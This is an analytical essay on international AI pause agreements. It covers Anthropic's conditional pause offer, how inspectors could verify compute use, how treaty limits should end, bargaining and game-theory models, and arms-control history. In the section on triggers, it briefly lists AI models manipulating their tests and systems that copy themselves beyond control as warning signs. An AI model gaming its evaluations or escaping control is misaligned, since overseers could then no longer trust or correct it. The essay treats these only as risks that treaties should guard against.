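Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a conditional offer of this kind in June 2026. In the company's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that AI now does much of the work of building AI. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development while safety research catches up. They "expect" that Anthropic would slow down or pause if developers had a way to check on each other and others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

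Anthropic could pause on its own immediately, but Favaro and Clark think this would mostly change which company is in front. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to confirm that the others had stopped, since a developer that quietly continued could take the lead. This is harder than counting missiles because training runs are easier to conceal than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union verified the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but Favaro and Clark note that such verification systems took decades to build.

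Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been more guarded in February. In an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he discussed AI systems that keep learning after release, which might be harder to keep safe. He was sceptical about treaties that would rule out a line of research like this, but said the idea "at least doesn't seem dead on arrival".

A conditional offer may cost very little to make. If a pause would cost a company C, and q is the chance that the conditions for it ever come about, the expected cost of the offer is:

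q × C

With C at $10 billion and q at 1 percent, that comes to $100 million, and the company pays nothing until its rivals agree. The timing also invites suspicion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, with a valuation of almost $1 trillion. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company had reportedly filed for the share sale days earlier. A company in that position gains from looking powerful and responsible, and a pause suits a market leader better than a company trying to catch up.

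Better verification would raise q above 1 percent, so a company that funds verification research raises the expected cost of its own promise. Anthropic has said it will do such research and help build the systems that a credible pause would require. The amount it spends on this will be better evidence of its intentions than the offer. Letting outside inspectors into its data centres before any rival did would be stronger evidence.

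Support for checks goes beyond one company's management. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) reports that on 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. Wagman thought it fair to ask whether such appeals served the companies' interests, but found them much harder to dismiss by September, when Amodei publicly called for "pacing the frontier". The American public also seems uneasy. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

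This suggests that many people near the frontier of AI would prefer mutual restraint to a race. But none of them can commit the US government, let alone the Chinese government, and governments' scores matter most in the example above.

### What inspectors would have to check

Most verification plans concern thousands of AI chips running for months, which is what frontier training takes. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to confirm that a country has accurately described its declared uses of large-scale compute and that those uses follow the rules. They would also have to confirm that the country has no undeclared uses, such as in a hidden data centre.

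Finding hidden compute starts with locating the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Later, chips could report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places, but manufacturers would first have to make the chips more secure. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* suggests that AI's massive infrastructure complicates monitoring a slowdown. Locating chips is easier because so few companies can make them that inspectors could track each one from the factory.

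Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. One method resembles a financial audit. The operator keeps a register of its computing jobs, and inspectors rerun some of them in a data centre that both sides trust. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 7 million, the remaining 200,000 are too few for a forbidden training run that needs a million. Inspectors would have to add up the unaccounted-for hours across sites and months. Governments would also need to build the trusted data centre, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

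Another method limits what the chips can do. Engineers could give a group of 128 chips fast connections to each other but very slow connections to anything else. The slow connections would carry enough data for a chatbot to answer its users, but not enough for the group to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

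Some agreements would require safety tests instead of a limit on training, so inspectors would need proof that the model they tested was the one in use. Chips with a secure area that runs only mutually approved code could provide that proof. Simple versions may be available soon, but existing chips might not withstand an attack by a determined state. Baker and colleagues also point out that a country can comply with a technical rule without reducing the risk that prompted it.

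Baker and colleagues combine these tools, and several that rely on people, into six verification methods. A full version of any one method could in principle verify an agreement by itself. The table also includes Scher and Thiergart's estimate for the network devices.

| Method | What it would check | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has been running, from confidential logs | Some versions are common, but major security problems remain and countries may have to replace older chips |
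| Devices that read data passing between chips | Whether this traffic matches the work that the operator declared | Engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then add it to existing chips |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing at a site | Researchers must solve technical problems, and governments must build sensors and trusted data centres |
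| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Ready to set up, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Any violation, through inconsistent answers | Fairly simple, with precedents, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Agencies already exist, but other countries may find their evidence hard to check |

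The methods that depend on people are the closest to ready. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent one-in-three chance of exposing a violation, together they would expose about 70 percent of violations. That would be enough to deter the government that scores racing alone at 4, but not the one that scores it at 10. The true figure could well be lower, because whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on the same staff's willingness to talk.

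In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimate that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require countries to install special-purpose devices in data centres and build a separate data centre, verified by each side, where computers could check the results without revealing secrets. Harack and colleagues are less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe.

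Those few years start when governments begin serious work, so the estimate does not mean the devices will be ready by 2028. Baker and colleagues also warn that states could probably get around the chip-based methods and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. The three reports broadly agree, but some of the same people wrote them. Miles Brundage and Aaron Scher each worked on two, and Scher also led the MIRI draft treaty.

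### Human inspectors instead of new devices

AI Frontiers, an online magazine, published a guest commentary in August 2026 that says there is no need to wait for this technology. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could enter the buildings, question employees and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. Companies already collect most of this information for their own purposes. Inspectors could use AI to search it for possible violations, then investigate the results themselves.

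Inspectors with this much access could detect activities that a limit on compute would miss, such as a company letting AI agents carry out AI research without supervision, or using further training to improve a model's abilities in a forbidden area. To look for projects outside the known companies, they would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips they had found, and then check satellite images and electricity data.

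If giving inspectors greater access can replace unfinished verification technology, the technical terms for a slowdown already exist and only political will is missing, as the commentary argues. Scher and Thiergart also think that greater access can often do this. But governments would have to concede much more under a treaty that depends on such access. Inspectors would see a rival's trade secrets, although the commentary argues that foreign spies can already steal many of these. A government might accept a sealed device in its data centres but refuse to let Chinese or American officials read its companies' messages. For that government, the lack of such a device would still be what prevents an agreement.

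### When to stop and when to start again

Favaro and Clark note that for a pause to be credible, its terms must also specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Verification only helps once governments have settled these terms, since inspectors need to know what to look for.

Wagman's answer to the first is to agree on warning signs in advance. The United States and China are unlikely to agree on privacy, censorship or military AI, but neither benefits if someone loses control of a system that can copy itself or help make biological weapons. They could therefore choose indicators that such a system is close, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual growth in compute. If the indicators showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow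 or pause specified activities. Wagman considers this more realistic than a permanent speed limit.

The two governments would still have to agree on numbers early. Claude's share of Anthropic's new code rose from the low single digits to more than 80 percent in about fifteen months. If a treaty had set the trigger at 50 percent, developers would have passed it before most negotiations get very far. Each side might also claim that its models were still below the trigger, so the treaty would still need inspectors.

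Negotiators have paid less attention to how limits end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at past treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. The treaties mainly cover how a single state may leave. Such criteria matter more for AI, because a government that gives up large economic benefits will want to know when it can have them back.

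The obvious options for how long a treaty's limits on AI should last each have a drawback. With a fixed expiry date, everyone can tell when the limits end, but developers who expected no renewal could spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts could decide when AI had become safe enough, but governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council and resent its power over them. A permanent treaty might keep limits in place long after researchers had solved the problem. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. States could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

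Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, based on how fast an outsider could catch up. A country that has not signed might acquire enough chips to match the leading signatories and start building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished. Only about 28 percent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less.

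The MIRI draft requires twelve months instead, and MIRI adds that a departing state would have to spend that year helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and anything else it could use to build superintelligence. The periods differ because Finke assumes that signatories cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's build-up and so need to be able to leave quickly, while MIRI expects members to hold most of the world's AI hardware and so sees a departing member as the greater danger. If members could track chips well enough to stop an outsider from catching up, Finke's reason for a short notice period would mostly no longer apply. But a government that doubts the tracking will probably not sign a treaty that takes a year to leave.

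### Countries that stay out

MIRI argues that a single country that stayed out of an agreement, which is Leicht's worry, would struggle to get AI chips. American companies design most of them, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three companies in South Korea and the United States dominate the market for the memory they need. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could cut off new supplies, and the country's existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

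MIRI also suggests rewarding members by letting them use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for beneficial purposes and by having richer members help poorer ones pay for monitoring. States that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and, if necessary, wider sanctions. MIRI admits that researchers could still move abroad, and that better algorithms might eventually let an outsider manage with fewer chips. The plan deals fairly well with small and medium-sized countries, but it assumes that the United States and China have already joined.

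OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a different inducement in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wants an international forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes this as using access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that executives and heads of state discussed the idea at a G7 summit in June. Capacity, a trade publication, reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also privately asked for a US-led coalition at the summit, and that Amodei's pitch centred on structured access to models.

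A country with no frontier models of its own might accept a good deal of oversight in return for access to them. China has less to gain. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so access would save Chinese developers roughly that long, and China would have to join a body under American leadership to get it. Other countries may also wonder whether they could rely on that access. In June, the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two new Anthropic models, and the company briefly had to withdraw them. Altman's forum would also set standards rather than stop anyone from training larger models, so joining it would require much less than MIRI proposes.

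Enforcement is also unsettled. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, argues that the G7 should accept the companies' offer only if the resulting standards are enforceable. Its model is financial regulation. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, can blacklist a country and damage its standing in financial markets, and national regulators make banks follow the international Basel rules on capital. Wagman, who chaired the task force's risk group, also looks to this experience for ways to cooperate without trust. But blacklists work best against countries that depend on the large financial markets more than those markets depend on them, so the threat would be much weaker against the United States or China.

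### Whether better terms also need political will

Several of these reports also support the opposing view, that political will is what limits agreements. Scher and Thiergart assume "substantial political will" and still conclude that most of the mechanisms they studied need years of research. Harack and colleagues' estimate is conditional on serious effort. Baker and colleagues list funding among the open challenges and name safety institutes, philanthropists and the US defence research agency DARPA as possible sources. Someone in government has to want verification enough to fund it and to let engineers test it on real data centres.

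If governments were eager for an agreement and lacked only a way to check it, they would probably be spending heavily on verification. In their July 2026 letter, the employees were still asking the US government to support such work, which suggests that governments were not. This evidence is incomplete, because governments may be doing some of the work in secret.

Research takes much less political will than a treaty. Officials can fund it without limiting companies or admitting foreign inspectors, and rivals can work on parts of it together before they agree on anything larger. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped later arms control, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Researchers have begun something similar for AI, though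 only in written papers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has both American and Chinese authors, argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate.

The best reason to start work on verification before governments are ready to sign an agreement is that most of the technical methods would take years to develop and install. If a crisis made governments willing to sign, that willingness might last only months. Without earlier investment, leaders would have to choose between admitting large numbers of each other's inspectors and signing an agreement they could not check.

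## How treaty terms and political will shape each other

The first three views differ on whether political will or treaty terms are scarce. People who hold the fourth view reject the assumption that the two are independent. A government's willingness to sign depends on the treaty's terms, and negotiators write those terms based on what governments will accept.

Most of the evidence that treaty terms and political will shape each other comes from research on trade, arms control and economic summits. Some of that research describes terms that created political will, and some describes terms so strong that governments became less willing to agree.

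### Negotiating abroad and at home

In 1978, the leaders of the large Western economies met in Bonn and agreed on an unusually specific package. West Germany promised extra stimulus worth 1 percent of its national output, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and the United States promised to stop holding down domestic oil prices. Each promise had powerful opponents at home, but the governments kept nearly all of them.

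*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) explains this by showing that a minority in every capital already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. German officials and trade unions who favoured a stimulus could not overcome the finance ministry and the central bank until the summit gave them something in return. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant to the end but privately favoured the policy. One official at Japan's finance ministry attributed the country's decision 70 percent to foreign pressure and 30 percent to internal politics. Putnam concludes that the governments would probably not have changed their policies as much without the agreement, and that the agreement would have failed without its supporters at home.

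Someone measuring political will before the summit would have found too little of it in all three countries. The package itself supplied the rest.

Putnam describes international negotiations as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with each other and with the people at home whose consent they need. A country's win-set is all the agreements that would gain that consent, and two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap. Dictatorships also have win-sets, because armies, ministries and trade unions can block an agreement even without a vote in a legislature.

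Suppose two countries are negotiating a limit between 0 and 100. One could get any limit up to 60 approved at home, and the other any limit of 40 or more, so they can agree on anything from 40 to 60. If the first country's legislature then refuses to go above 50, the range shrinks to between 40 and 50, which favours the first country. If the legislature refuses to go above 35, no deal is possible. A strict legislature can therefore help its country's negotiator as long as a deal remains possible, which gives negotiators a reason to exaggerate how strict their legislatures are.

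A win-set is smaller when two-thirds of a legislature must approve an agreement, or when voters are comfortable without one and so more willing to reject it. Treaty terms can enlarge the win-set. For example, some American opponents of higher oil prices would have accepted them in return for more export jobs. Those jobs depended on foreign demand, which an international deal could create but Congress could not create by itself. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage, and it works without changing anyone's preferences. It works best when negotiators aim concessions at people who might change their votes, because pleasing a legislator who already supports the treaty gains no votes.

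A divided country can be easier to reach a treaty with than a united one. Suppose 45 percent of legislators would accept only a limit on training AI, 45 percent would accept only a limit on deploying it, and 10 percent would accept either. Each limit would pass with 55 percent. If 90 percent accepted only a limit on training, a treaty limiting deployment would fail.

Putnam also distinguishes between governments that break a promise because they gain from cheating and sincere leaders who break one because they can't win approval at home. Inspectors can help with deliberate cheating, but they can't tell Beijing whether the US Senate will approve a treaty or whether the next president will keep it.

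The Bonn summit is an encouraging example, but it involved allies negotiating about economics. Putnam expects foreign pressure to persuade people less often in military negotiations, and to cause a backlash more often when it comes from an adversary. Arms talks also tend to divide a country into hawks and doves, and few people at home want what the other side is asking for. AI may be an exception, because many Americans want limits on American AI companies for their own reasons. A Chinese request for such limits would have supporters in the United States, though they might not want it known that China agreed with them.

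An executive can also block an agreement that the legislature would accept. Putnam cites evidence that about 80 percent of the US Senate and public would have accepted the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 with certain reservations, which Britain and France could also accept. The terms and most of the political will were available, but President Woodrow Wilson refused, and his veto was enough to prevent US ratification.

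Domestic politics can affect whether a treaty exists and how intrusive it is. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival's politics, such as after a change of leader or during social unrest, can make arms control possible. States that had relied on informal understandings hedge by signing agreements with light monitoring, while those that had expected to be deceived take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification.

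### What high compliance proves

Putnam mostly describes leaders who knew what they wanted and needed help getting it. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that governments also discover what they want while they negotiate. Before the United States can take a position on arms control, the State and Defense Departments, the military chiefs, the intelligence agencies and others have to debate what it should be. Officials who normally deal with immediate crises have to consider the country's longer-term interests. Talks might therefore build political will even when they start with little.

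Chayes and Chayes also think states tend to keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this, since there is no sensible way to measure compliance. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, which gives no clear compliance rate. They treat the tendency to comply as a useful assumption, for several reasons. Officials do not have time to reweigh the advantages and disadvantages of every rule, and bureaucracies normally follow rules once they exist. States can also decline to sign treaties that go against their interests. When a state does break a rule, it often has not deliberately chosen to cheat.

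Downs and colleagues call this the managerial school, because its members see most violations as problems to manage. They blame these violations on unclear treaty texts, governments with too little capacity, and social or economic changes that nobody controls. Their remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. On this view, an AI treaty would need clear rules and a competent secretariat more than sanctions.

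Downs and colleagues reply that a good compliance record may only show that states chose easy treaties. If a treaty capped AI training far above anything companies planned to attempt, compliance would be perfect. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge a real case, the whaling convention. Its members kept to their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed.

Downs and colleagues think deeper treaties would need better enforcement, though they do not object to shallow treaties as such. The punishment must at least offset what the violator gained, but it does not have to match the offence.

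The treaty need not specify that punishment. Dai notes that, according to Downs and colleagues, the United States and the Soviet Union kept some arms agreements partly because each expected the other to respond to any dramatic breach, although the texts had no formal enforcement provisions. The two governments' readiness to respond served the purpose of such provisions. Some environmental agreements instead make it worthwhile for each party to keep its promises.

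*Paths to Compliance* (2003), a study of the European Union, finds that enforcement and problem-solving work best together. But the EU has courts that its members accept, and no court could make the United States or China obey an AI treaty.

For frontier AI, Downs and colleagues have the stronger case, because the drafts ask for so much. But Chayes and Chayes may be right about how governments come to accept such demands. Officials who negotiate a modest agreement might come to see their interests differently and accept a deeper one later. A sign of this change would be governments accepting limits in the second agreement that they had refused in the first. The rate of compliance with the first agreement would not show whether it was happening.

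### Why a stronger treaty can be harder to agree

Even if deep treaties need strong enforcement, making it as strong as possible has a drawback, which the political scientist James Fearon pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). States usually have many possible agreements to choose from, and they disagree about which is best. The longer they expect an agreement to last, the more reason they have to hold out for the version they prefer.

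For example, suppose two countries could both gain from a treaty, but each prefers a different version that would give it 2 more points every year. Each country loses 4 points for every year without a treaty. If they expect the treaty to collapse after three years, a country would get only 6 extra points from its preferred version, so it would lose by holding out for more than a year and a half. If strong enforcement would keep the treaty in force for twenty years, the country would get 40 extra points, so it could hold out for almost ten years and still gain overall.

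A weakness that makes a treaty unreliable can also make it easier to sign, because countries worry less about an unfavourable clause if they expect to escape it soon.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* discusses the same tension between the gains from cooperating and each side's wish for the best terms. It also holds that arms control has to let states prove they are complying without exposing themselves to spies. But it argues that the two sides must first be open to a deal in principle, and that they currently are not.

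A lasting limit on AI would raise the stakes in this way because it might preserve whatever lead one country had when the limit began. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If so, it makes sense for China to keep catching up before it signs, even if it wants a treaty eventually. Salib proposes that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle trade.

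In Putnam's terms, such a threat would enlarge China's win-set by making the absence of an agreement worse for China. It might also strengthen the Chinese officials who most distrust the United States, since the pressure would come from a rival. A gentler option is to give the first treaty a shorter term, perhaps a fixed initial period like Finke's. That would lower the stakes of the bargaining, but the parties would still be tempted to race as the term neared its end.

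### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections can also make a treaty less attractive, because inspectors who can see that a base has no forbidden weapons can also see how to attack it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use this risk to explain why rivals seldom agree to build fewer weapons, even though weapons are expensive and both sides could often gain. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain it, because a state could let its rival look around until the rival was satisfied.

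In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could build weapons and another monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. It must also reveal little enough that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than use what it has learned to attack or to win an arms race. If t is the level of monitoring, a treaty that relies on inspections needs:

t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max

The minimum, t_min, rises when a state could cheat quickly or would gain a lot of power by cheating. It also rises when the forbidden activity resembles an innocent one, because inspectors have to look more closely. The maximum, t_max, falls when the places inspectors must visit contain other secrets. If t_min is higher than t_max, no amount of inspection will work, because any amount that would convince the monitoring state would leave the other state too exposed.

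The model also implies that the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. With perfect monitoring, a state would learn of cheating immediately and could respond just as it would have without a treaty. It would therefore lose nothing by trying one, and both sides would save the cost of the arms race.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 American invasion. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States wanted proof that they had stopped. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but he lived there, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal safety. Meanwhile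 the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at these sites, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

Those officials saw a government refuse inspections and wrongly concluded that it was unwilling to disarm. It would be easy to make the same mistake with AI. If China or the United States refused to let inspectors into a data centre, it might want to cheat, but it might also be afraid of what else the inspectors would find.

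Negotiations between the world wars show how this problem can decide what a treaty covers. Governments could count each other's battleships through spies and newspapers, so the Washington Naval Treaty did not need inspectors. Aircraft were harder to check because a factory that made civilian planes could soon make bombers. Checking land and air forces would have required inspections, and Britain did not want anyone to see how few military supplies it had. Its navy minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have made France doubt British promises of protection. Money and public opinion gave governments reasons to want arms control, but they could limit only what they could safely check, so the great powers limited large warships and left armies and air forces alone.

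Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that domestic politics obstructs arms control only because of this trade-off. Hawks at home demand inspections so thorough that the other side refuses them. This probably happens often, but "only" is too strong. Their cases show that the trade-off was present when talks failed, but not that the talks would have succeeded without it. They argue, for example, that the Iraq war would have been avoided without the trade-off. But the United States was working to overthrow Saddam, and complete openness might not have persuaded it to stop.

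Several features of AI make the trade-off severe. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want to limit the valuable civilian ones. An inspector who checks whether a chip is doing civilian or military work may learn military and trade secrets. Inspections also reveal more about a closed society, because outsiders know less about it to begin with, so China may have more to fear from them than the United States does.

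Coe and Vaynman suggest handing inspections to a neutral organisation that reports only whether a state is complying, but both sides would have to trust it not to leak. Better satellites and other remote sensors can reduce the need for inspectors. Negotiators can also redesign the inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to ban one class of missiles with the help of a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing how other missiles worked. Many of the AI verification devices researchers have proposed are attempts to do the same for chips.

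### A worked example

A short calculation can combine these arguments. The numbers are invented. Suppose a government signs a treaty if:

b − p(1 − d)L − c − kd > 0

Here b is what the government expects to gain from mutual restraint, p is the chance that its rival cheats, d is the chance that inspectors catch the cheating in time, and L is the loss if they do not. The term c is the domestic political damage from signing. The last term, kd, is the harm to its security from being inspected, which grows as inspections become more thorough.

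Let p be 0.5, L be 60 and c be 2. Without inspections, the government expects to lose 30 points to cheating and another 2 at home, so it signs only if b is above 32. The table shows how much detection it needs in order to sign when b is lower.

| Gain from restraint (b) | Security cost (k) | Detection needed (d) | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No level is enough | Political will |
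| 10 | 0 | Above 0.73 | Verification, if d is lower than this |
| 20 | 0 | Above 0.40 | Verification, if d is lower than this |
| 10 | 10 | No level is enough | Less revealing inspections, or more political will |
| 20 | 10 | Above 0.60 | Verification, if d is lower than this |

When b is 1, even perfect inspections that cost nothing leave the government 1 point short. In this case, the people who put political will first are right, and more work on verification would be wasted. The treaty could still pass if a concession to some domestic group cut c from 2 to below 1, as Putnam's theory suggests.

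When b is 10 and inspections have no security cost, the government wants restraint but will not sign unless inspectors can catch at least about three-quarters of cheating. If current methods catch only half, weak verification is the obstacle. But if a frightening accident raised b from 10 to 18, the government would sign with the methods it already had. Stronger political will could therefore make up for weak verification, which the rule that the lower score decides the outcome does not allow for.

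Coe and Vaynman worry about the case where b and k are both 10. More inspection helps, but even perfect detection leaves the government 2 points short, because inspections subtract 10. An engineer who halved that loss would make a treaty possible with detection above 0.88, and a campaigner who raised b above 12 would also make one possible if detection were good enough. Since either change could work, the choice between them depends on which is easier to make.

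If k were greater than 30, each additional inspection would harm security more than it helped, and stricter verification would make the government less willing to sign.

The calculation holds p at 0.5, although a rival that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. If p instead falls linearly as detection rises, reaching zero when detection is perfect, the government with a b of 10 and no security cost only needs detection above 0.48. The domestic cost c might also depend on the inspections, since they could reassure hawks or anger companies. The formula assumes that discovering a cheat in time prevents the whole loss, but a government can catch a cheat without stopping it. The formula also ignores the government's own temptation to cheat and the bargaining over which version of the treaty to sign. The rival has to pass the same test with its own numbers, and neither government knows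 the other's.

### What kind of game the United States and China are playing

Simple models of AI competition between the United States and China seem to contradict each other, mainly because they assume different payoffs.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, consider two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Each country chooses careful or accelerated development. The first to build AGI receives A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost, R, for the added risk of catastrophe. Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances of winning. A careful country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, x. Accelerating against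 a careful rival pays if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > R

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The left side is then 16. If R is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both accelerate and get 50 each, when they would have got 60 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If R is 25, a country loses by accelerating alone, so two careful countries have no reason to change course. But if either expects the other to accelerate, it will accelerate too, and both end up with 35. This is a coordination game, in which each country mainly needs to be confident that the other will be careful.

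Despite its title, the RAND report finds that whether AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how leaders compare the prize with the danger.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, any of which could bring AGI. If R is 10 and each country sticks to one strategy, careful development can survive if it has a higher payoff until AGI arrives, perhaps because customers prefer safer products. With a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, its payoff has to be about 0.7 points higher per round than the payoff from accelerating. With a 50 percent chance, it has to be 6 points higher. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer, which is also when the danger may be easiest to see.

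Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, compare AI to a different game, the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so no hunter gains by leaving the group, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after a rabbit. They argue that the comparison fits because one country's use of a model does not stop another from using it. For example, anyone can run the open models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The stag represents the profit from trade and the chance to prevent dangerous mistakes, such as a crisis that escalates because each side overestimates the other.

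This is a reasonable account of commercial AI. It fits military AI less well, because two countries can share a model but cannot both have a military advantage over each other. Babic and Wong also describe cooperation in general, while Abraham and colleagues ask whether countries would slow down. The United States and China could be in a stag hunt over trade and accident prevention but in a prisoner's dilemma over who builds AGI first.

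In November, Craig Martin and Michael Kelly made the case for restraint in two articles. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. In a single round between two self-interested countries, mutual restraint can be stable only if neither would do better by racing while the other holds back. That could be because leaders fear a catastrophe, or because a treaty would catch and punish a country that raced. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) adds that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If so, treaty terms could help make restraint rational.

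In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to race, racing alone scored 4 and mutual restraint scored 3, which made it a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone scores 2 instead and the other scores stay the same, the example becomes a stag hunt, and a government should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so. The confidence that Wagman thinks each side needs would then mean better than even odds that the other will hold back.

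Game theory cannot show whether racing alone is worth 4 or 2. That depends on how leaders judge the military value of AI, the chance of disaster and the likely response of their rivals. Leaders may also disagree. In the RAND example, suppose Washington puts the shared harm from a catastrophe at 25, but Beijing puts it at 10. Beijing would accelerate whatever Washington did, so Washington would accelerate too. Washington would prefer that both countries were careful, but more political will on its side would not change the outcome.

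Persuading Beijing that the danger is greater would help, and changing the treaty might too. If the treaty guaranteed the country that came second a larger share of the benefits, raising B from 20 to 60, the gain from accelerating against a careful rival would fall from 16 to 8. That is less than the loss of 10 that Beijing already expects, so Beijing would have a reason to hold back if it trusted Washington to do the same and to share the benefits afterwards.

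## Nuclear arms control: were inspections the obstacle or the excuse?

The United States and the Soviet Union argued about inspections for more than forty years, often over treaties that both governments said they wanted. Their record is a rough test of whether better terms can bring agreement. If a government sincerely fears cheating, it should object less once its rival concedes on inspections or detection improves. If it is using inspections as an excuse, it will probably respond to a concession by raising a new objection or withdrawing its own offer.

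### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to eliminate nuclear weapons. An international authority would control the development and use of atomic energy, and the United States would hand over its own programme in stages as the authority became effective. Five days later, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the production and use of nuclear weapons, then work out how to make sure everyone obeyed.

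*The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats the American and Soviet positions on inspections as sincere. Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty without controls, while the Soviet government thought inspections without disarmament were espionage. In the late 1950s, the Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin compared the American approach to arguing about how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. An American could have replied that there is no point in shooting the bear if nobody can preserve the skin. Tsarapkin's argument is close to the view that an AI treaty needs political will first, and the American reply is close to the view that the terms are missing.

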